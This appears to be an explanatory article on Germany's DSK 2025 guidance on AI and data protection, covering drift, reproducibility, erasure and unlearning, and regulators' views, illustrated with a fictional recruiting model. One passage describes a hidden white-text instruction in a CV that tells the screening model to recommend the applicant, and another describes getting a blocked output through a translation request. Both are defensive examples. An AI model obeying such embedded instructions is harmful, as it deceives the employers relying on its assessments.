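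The DSK also wants operators to notice drift, which occurs when the world or the model changes and the results become less reliable. Suppose the company stops requiring a university degree, but the model still favours graduates. Each month, recruiters assess 200 applications without seeing the model's recommendations. Their rate of disagreement with the model rises from 17 to 24 percent, which is unlikely to be chance, so the company needs to retrain the model. If the recruiters had seen the recommendations first, they might have followed them and hidden the problem.

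Input filters should catch attempts to deceive the system. An applicant could, for instance, use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to recommend inviting them. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful results, can reveal such weaknesses. The DSK recommends it especially for publicly available systems.

Another risk arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search function supplies a language model with documents relevant to each question. Every time someone updates the documents, the operator must check whether all users are allowed to see the new ones. If the personnel department adds 300 medical certificates to a folder of job descriptions, all 60 recruiters could learn about colleagues' illnesses by asking the system.

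The DSK saw no AI-specific requirements for unlinkability in operation. This is surprising because, when discussing development, it described AI systems as very well suited to linking data. For example, a recruiter could ask the company's language model whether an applicant is likely to have children soon. The general rules forbid this use of the data, but developers would have benefited from advice on preventing it.

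### What changed from 2019

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Controllers | Manufacturers and developers |
| Life cycle | Six phases | Four phases |
| Table of measures | 69 rows | None |
| Risk from AI | Usually high | Can be high |
| Choice of model | Prefer deterministic and comprehensible systems; justify a neural network | Prefer models that need less personal data and make people's rights easier to exercise, if they perform well enough |
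| Decision support | A person approves or rejects high-risk decisions | The same safeguard is one option among several; decision-relevant outputs must be deterministic and reproducible |

The DSK combined refinement, training and validation into one development phase, and use and feedback into one operation phase. It also added an introduction phase. Because the DSK dropped the table, developers have to extract their own checklist from the text, but they can no longer mistake an incomplete table for the whole list.

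The 2025 guidance no longer includes the machine-readable policy, the black-box tests or the information about narrowly missed thresholds, but it keeps the written hypothesis about how each category of data affects the results. Developers must still document the experiments that led to their design, but they no longer have to show that a decision tree would have been inadequate. The DSK did not explain its choices. A duty to justify every neural network may have seemed pointless by 2025, since language models are neural networks.

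### Can a language model be deterministic and reproducible?

The DSK stated that decisions with legal or similarly serious effects may be based on probabilities but not on chance. It concluded that in systems that support decisions, the decision-relevant content of the output must be deterministic and reproducible, but it did not define these terms. "Deterministic" usually means that the same input produces the same output. This meaning fits the new text better than the DSK's stricter 2019 definition, which hardly any language model could meet.

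Even this is a problem for language models at their usual settings. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the company's model gives "invite" a probability of 62 percent and "reject" 38 percent. If a recruiter submits the same CV three times, there is a 71 percent chance that the answers will not all be the same.

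The company could fix the random generator's starting number, known as the seed, so that the same CV always produces the same answer. But another seed might have produced the opposite answer, so the result would still depend on chance, which the DSK rules out. Storing the first answer and showing it again has the same flaw.

A better solution is for the company to skip the draw and read the 62 percent directly from the model. It then applies its fixed rule, which recommends an invitation for anything above 60 percent. Tiny rounding differences can remain, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order depending on their workload. These differences could move a borderline case from "invite" to "no recommendation", but are very unlikely to move one from "invite" to "reject", since those two outcomes are 20 percentage points apart.

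The summary is more difficult. Its wording is allowed to vary, because the DSK's requirement covers only content relevant to the decision. But if the model mentions a master's degree in one version and omits it in the next, the recruiter may decide differently. The company can make the model always choose the most probable word, but a rounding difference early in the text can still change the rest. It would be safer to replace the free summary with fixed fields for qualifications and experience, and have the software check each entry against the CV.

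To reproduce a recommendation months later, the company also needs the same model, instructions, software and retrieved documents. It therefore has to keep old versions of the model, but the DSK wants operators to delete obsolete versions unless logging or transparency duties require keeping them. A company that rents a model online depends on its provider to keep the old version available.

A reproducible system can still treat people arbitrarily. The company could run 500 CVs through its model twice and get identical recommendations, then change only the layout and get different recommendations for 30 of them. The model would meet the reproducibility requirement, but the recommendations for 6 percent of these applicants would depend on how they had formatted their CVs. The DSK's separate robustness requirement covers this problem, so the company has to test for both reproducibility and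 robustness.

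## Deletion from trained models and the response since June 2025

In 2019 the conference left open how to delete a person's data from a model already trained on it. The rule it set out for this in 2025 is probably the most demanding in the guidance.

### The rule on erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure of their data on certain grounds, for example if the controller no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. If such a ground applies, the DSK requires complete deletion. This covers inputs and outputs, especially if the developer reuses them for training, and also the model if it "contains" the information. The DSK generally assumes it does if the information was in the training data and also appeared in an output.

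The developer then normally has to train a new model without the data or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model so that it no longer reflects that data. Developers who choose unlearning must prove that no one can still tell from the model that the data was in the training set.

Until then, developers must use safeguards such as input and output filters, but the DSK does not count these as deletion. A filter that blocks an address leaves the address in the model, and someone who gets around the filter can still extract it.

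A model may also contain information that has never appeared in an output. The DSK says its assumption applies "at least" when both conditions are met, but it does not say how hard a developer must search for hidden data.

Article 17 makes exceptions to the right to erasure, for instance for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research, but not for technical difficulty. The DSK gives logging duties and public health as examples of exceptions. For high-risk systems, the DSK may expect methods still at the research stage, such as unlearning. If these do not reduce the risk enough, the developer may not be allowed to operate the system.

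According to the DSK, developers have to plan for deletion during design. They need an internal procedure and a way to search the raw data for a particular person. If two models perform well enough, developers should prefer the one they can retrain faster. The DSK also mentions support vector machines, which keep some of their training examples, so a developer can sometimes find and remove a person's data directly.

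### Correction and restriction

The DSK is more willing to accept filters for the other two rights. If training data about someone are wrong, the developer must correct them on request. People can also demand the correction of a false output, which the developer must make before anyone processes the output further. The developer must also prevent the error from recurring, and a filter that replaces the false statement can be enough for this.

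Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026) explain to Bavaria's public bodies in *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung* that the work needed to correct an error depends on where it came from. Correcting the output may be enough if a user typed in a wrong date, but if the system has since learned from the error, the developer may have to retrain it extensively. Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues also cite a complaint that the privacy organisation noyb filed against OpenAI in April 2024, after the company rejected a request to correct or delete a false date of birth.

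Restriction means marking stored data to limit their future use, for example while the parties dispute their accuracy. For this purpose, the DSK treats training data and logs like any other data. For models, it refers developers to the rules on erasure, but lets them use filters that recognise and block the restricted data.

### One erasure request, step by step

Suppose a rejected applicant learns that the fictional IT company trained its model on her CV. She objects and asks for erasure. The company has no overriding reason to keep using the CV, so it has to comply. It normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It may keep a record of her rejection in case she sues for discrimination, but that does not justify keeping her CV in the training set.

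The company removed all names before training, so it can find the CV only because it kept a separate list linking application numbers to names. It then deletes the CV from the raw data, the training set and the backups.

It then gives the model the first half of the CV, and the model reproduces the second half. The information was in the training data and has appeared in an output, so the company must assume that the model contains it. The company immediately installs a filter that blocks her career history. The filter works in German, but a tester who asks for an English translation still gets the whole text.

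Next, the company tries two unlearning methods and checks them with a membership test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data. The company averages the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of the CV, given the words before it. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text. To get a baseline, the company trains 20 models in the same way but without her CV.

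| Invented test result | Average probability of the next word | Reproduces the second half? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | Yes |
| Original model with filter | 76% | Only in translation |
| 20 comparison models | 11–14% | No |
| After method A | 1% | No |
| After method B | 12% | No |

Method A trained the model to avoid the text of the CV, which lowered the probability it gave the CV's words to 1 percent. A model that had never seen the CV would give them 11 to 14 percent. Anyone who knows this can tell that the company tried to remove the CV and that it was therefore in the training data, so the method fails the DSK's test.

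Method B passes, but the company should also test translations and rewritten versions, and repeat the test after further training. If it trains the model on 500 new applications from other people and the average for her CV then rises from 12 to 40 percent, method B had only hidden the CV.

Each comparison model in this procedure is already trained without her CV, so the company could use one of them instead of applying unlearning. Unlearning saves work only if the company tests a method thoroughly on a sample of CVs and then relies on it for later requests, with a quicker check each time. It is unclear whether a supervisory authority would accept this, because the DSK asks for proof concerning the particular data.

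The company could have reduced the retraining needed for each deletion by dividing its 15,680 training applications into 16 groups of 980 from the start, training a separate version of the model on each group and averaging the versions' recommendations. To delete one CV, it would then have to retrain only one of the 16 versions. If the combined system differed from the recruiters in 18 percent of cases instead of 17, they would disagree in 120 more cases a year. The DSK's preference for models that are quick to retrain would favour this design if the company considers the results good enough.

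Finally, the company replaces and deletes every copy of the old model, even though it can no longer reproduce old recommendations exactly. If a logging or transparency duty requires it to keep a copy, that copy still contains her CV.

### Does unlearning work in large models?

The invented company uses 15,680 applications to adapt an existing model. Developers of large general-purpose models have much more to gain from unlearning, because a single training run can take them months, but they also find it harder to prove that unlearning worked.

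Guttenberg and colleagues write that removing individual personal data is often difficult or disproportionately expensive, or impairs the system, and that many generative systems may be unable to "forget" at all. They cite a report for the European Data Protection Board in which Kris Shrishak distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning and raises concerns about these methods. Exact unlearning produces a model that could have come from training without the data, as with the 16 groups. Approximate unlearning changes the existing parameters in an attempt to get close to that result.

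They also mention ReLearn, a 2025 method that uses additional data and fine-tuning to make a language model unlearn more effectively. They say such methods are meant either to remove data or to make the system less likely to output them. Making output less likely is not enough for the DSK, since a model that no longer repeats a CV can still reveal that the CV was in its training data.

The digital industry association Bitkom is more pessimistic. Its 2025 guide, *Künstliche Intelligenz & Datenschutz*, states that current technology cannot remove or change individual personal information in the parameters of a large language model. This is too sweeping if it includes retraining, which removes the data but is expensive. For approximate unlearning, both guides offer expert judgement rather than test results, so they do not establish how well the latest methods work.

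If a very large model was trained on a text only once, the trace may be too faint for a membership test to detect even before unlearning. Passing the test afterwards is then weak evidence that the text was removed. A developer should therefore first show that the test detects the data in the original model, as it did in the example, where the original model scored 76 percent.

### Does a model contain personal data at all?

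Developers have to delete data from a model only if the model contains personal data. If it does not, they can also store, sell or export the model without applying the GDPR to it.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in theses of 15 July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because they break text into fragments and retain only numbers that represent statistical relationships between the fragments. It concluded that people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. In its view, training must still comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

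The argument is plausible for most people whose names appear in a very large training set, because it may never be possible to recover anything about them from the model. It is weaker for the CVs that the hypothetical model can complete. The model could contain a job title even though no single parameter does, just as a compressed file contains text even though no single bit contains a readable word.

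The European Data Protection Board took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to assess each model individually.

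The company's original model, which completed 7 of 1,000 CVs, would probably fail this test. Suppose the company retrains it with differential privacy, and it then completes none of the 1,000. Statistically, it could still have memorised up to about 0.3 percent of the training set, or 47 CVs. The Board did not set a number for "insignificant", so the company would also need to show that the model withstands stronger attacks.

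The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. As Bitkom summarises it, the same developer's further use of the model for the same purpose is also unlawful. A company that adopts someone else's model must make reasonable inquiries into how it was trained. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach generally no longer affects its use.

Bitkom reports that the Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg authorities supported the opinion and that the Federal Commissioner welcomed it. But its source for the Federal Commissioner's reaction is an October 2024 press release, which predates the opinion and concerns different guidelines.

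The DSK's 2025 guidance follows the Board's approach. It says that neural networks trained on personal data "can" themselves relate to identifiable people, and it applies the rights to correction, erasure and restriction to models that are not anonymous. It is unknown whether Hamburg voted for this text or abstained.

### The industry's advice

Bitkom leans towards Hamburg's view, but its practical advice does not depend on it. It recommends that companies generally refuse to erase or correct personal data in a trained language model, because doing so is technically impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It advises them to explain and document the refusal, delete the data from future training sets, and aim for de facto deletion in the next training cycle as far as is feasible and economically sensible. In the meantime, filters can suppress the information. If people ask whether the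 model contains data about them, Bitkom says companies can in effect answer that they do not know.

Bitkom was not responding to the 2025 guidance. It last checked its sources in May and June 2025, and its reading list still contains the 2019 position paper. But Bitkom rejects the core of the DSK's rule, and because it represents more than 2,200 companies, developers are likely to receive both pieces of advice.

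Bitkom's position is legally vulnerable. Article 17 has no general exception for disproportionate effort. For access requests, Bitkom relies on Article 11, which applies when a controller cannot identify the person. But an applicant who sends in her CV may have supplied what the company needs to look for her data. Bitkom itself also says, in its section on deletion policies, that an AI must be able to carry out erasure requests efficiently and completely.

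Bitkom's practical objection is stronger. If retraining takes three months and 50 people a month ask for erasure, a developer who starts again after each request will never finish. Bitkom advises collecting the requests, filtering the data in the meantime and leaving it out of the next version. The DSK allows filters as a temporary solution but does not say how long they may be used. If a new model appears every six months, the two positions may differ little in practice. If the developer has no plans for a new model, Bitkom's advice could leave the data in place indefinitely.

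Guttenberg and colleagues agree with the DSK that filters alone are not sufficient. If deletion is not yet technically possible, the controller may use substitutes only for a limited time and must switch once a suitable method exists.

However, they accept a "deletion equivalent", which makes data permanently unrecognisable so that further processing is impossible or would take unreasonable effort. They cite a conference resolution of December 2025 for the term. This standard could be easier to meet than the June 2025 test, because a specialist might still detect that a CV was in the training data even though nobody could reasonably recover its contents. They add that effective access restrictions can also satisfy the duty to erase, which is hard to reconcile with the DSK's demand for complete deletion.

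A public body that buys a finished model usually cannot change the training data. Guttenberg and colleagues therefore advise it to secure the manufacturer's cooperation by contract and to check before use that data can be corrected and deleted. The body remains responsible for what it does with the model.

### How the authorities have followed up

Direct criticism of the 2025 guidance is harder to find than references to it, many of which only point readers to the text. The Baden-Württemberg data protection commissioner's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), for example, indexes 13 guides from German and other authorities. It refers readers to the guidance for accuracy, data minimisation, transparency, erasure and data protection by design, among other subjects, but marks it as not covering what counts as personal data. That is slightly unfair, since the DSK does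 briefly address the question for models.

The commissioner finds the authorities' interpretations largely uniform. But the same index refers to the Hamburg theses and to Opinion 28/2024, which differ on whether people have any rights over a language model. The Federal Commissioner's entry is a list of short questions from 2024, so it cannot show how that office has applied the guidance. It is also unclear whether any developer has retrained a model because of the guidance.

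The AI working group turned first to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to the minutes of 17 September (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Protokoll 3. Zwischenkonferenz der DSK*, 2025), the members wanted to adopt the group's paper quickly and consult on it afterwards. In its press release of 17 October, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) presented the 18-page paper as its third publication on AI systems since 2024 and linked to the June guidance.

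The method can make deletion much easier. If the fictional company keeps CVs in a searchable folder instead of training on them, it can delete a CV from the folder and the search index without changing the model. The Datenschutzkonferenz warned that the method does not solve the legal problems of an unlawfully trained language model. The method may be part of a solution, for instance because it allows companies to use smaller models on their own computers.

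The minutes of the Datenschutzkonferenz's meeting of 11 and 12 December contain no plan to revise the June guidance (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025). The conference asked the AI working group to comment on proposed changes to the AI Act. It also paused work on a paper about applying the Board's planned guidelines on anonymisation, which a court judgment of September 2025 had delayed. Developers who wanted to show that their model was anonymous therefore had to wait longer for common criteria.

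At the same meeting, the members unanimously adopted a resolution calling for IT manufacturers to take responsibility under the GDPR. This would help with a problem in the guidance, which mainly addresses manufacturers although the GDPR places most duties on controllers. A manufacturer that sells software without processing personal data itself may not be a controller.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 1 March 2026, Guttenberg and colleagues still described both texts as proposals. The Datenschutzkonferenz responded to the planned GDPR rules on AI with its December resolution, which passed with 16 votes in favour, none against and one abstention.

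One proposed article would confirm that developers can rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data for AI, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh theirs. This could make training easier to justify, but people could still object and ask for erasure.

Another change would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that end up in a training set or model by accident. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to effectively prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A reliable filter could then become a lasting solution for these data, whereas the DSK accepts filters only until the developer has deleted the data.

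The proposal would not add the same exception to Article 17. If the invented company found a reference to an illness in its model, it might be allowed to keep the reference behind a filter. But if the applicant then asked for erasure, the company would still have to delete the reference, unless a court applied the exception to Article 17 as well.
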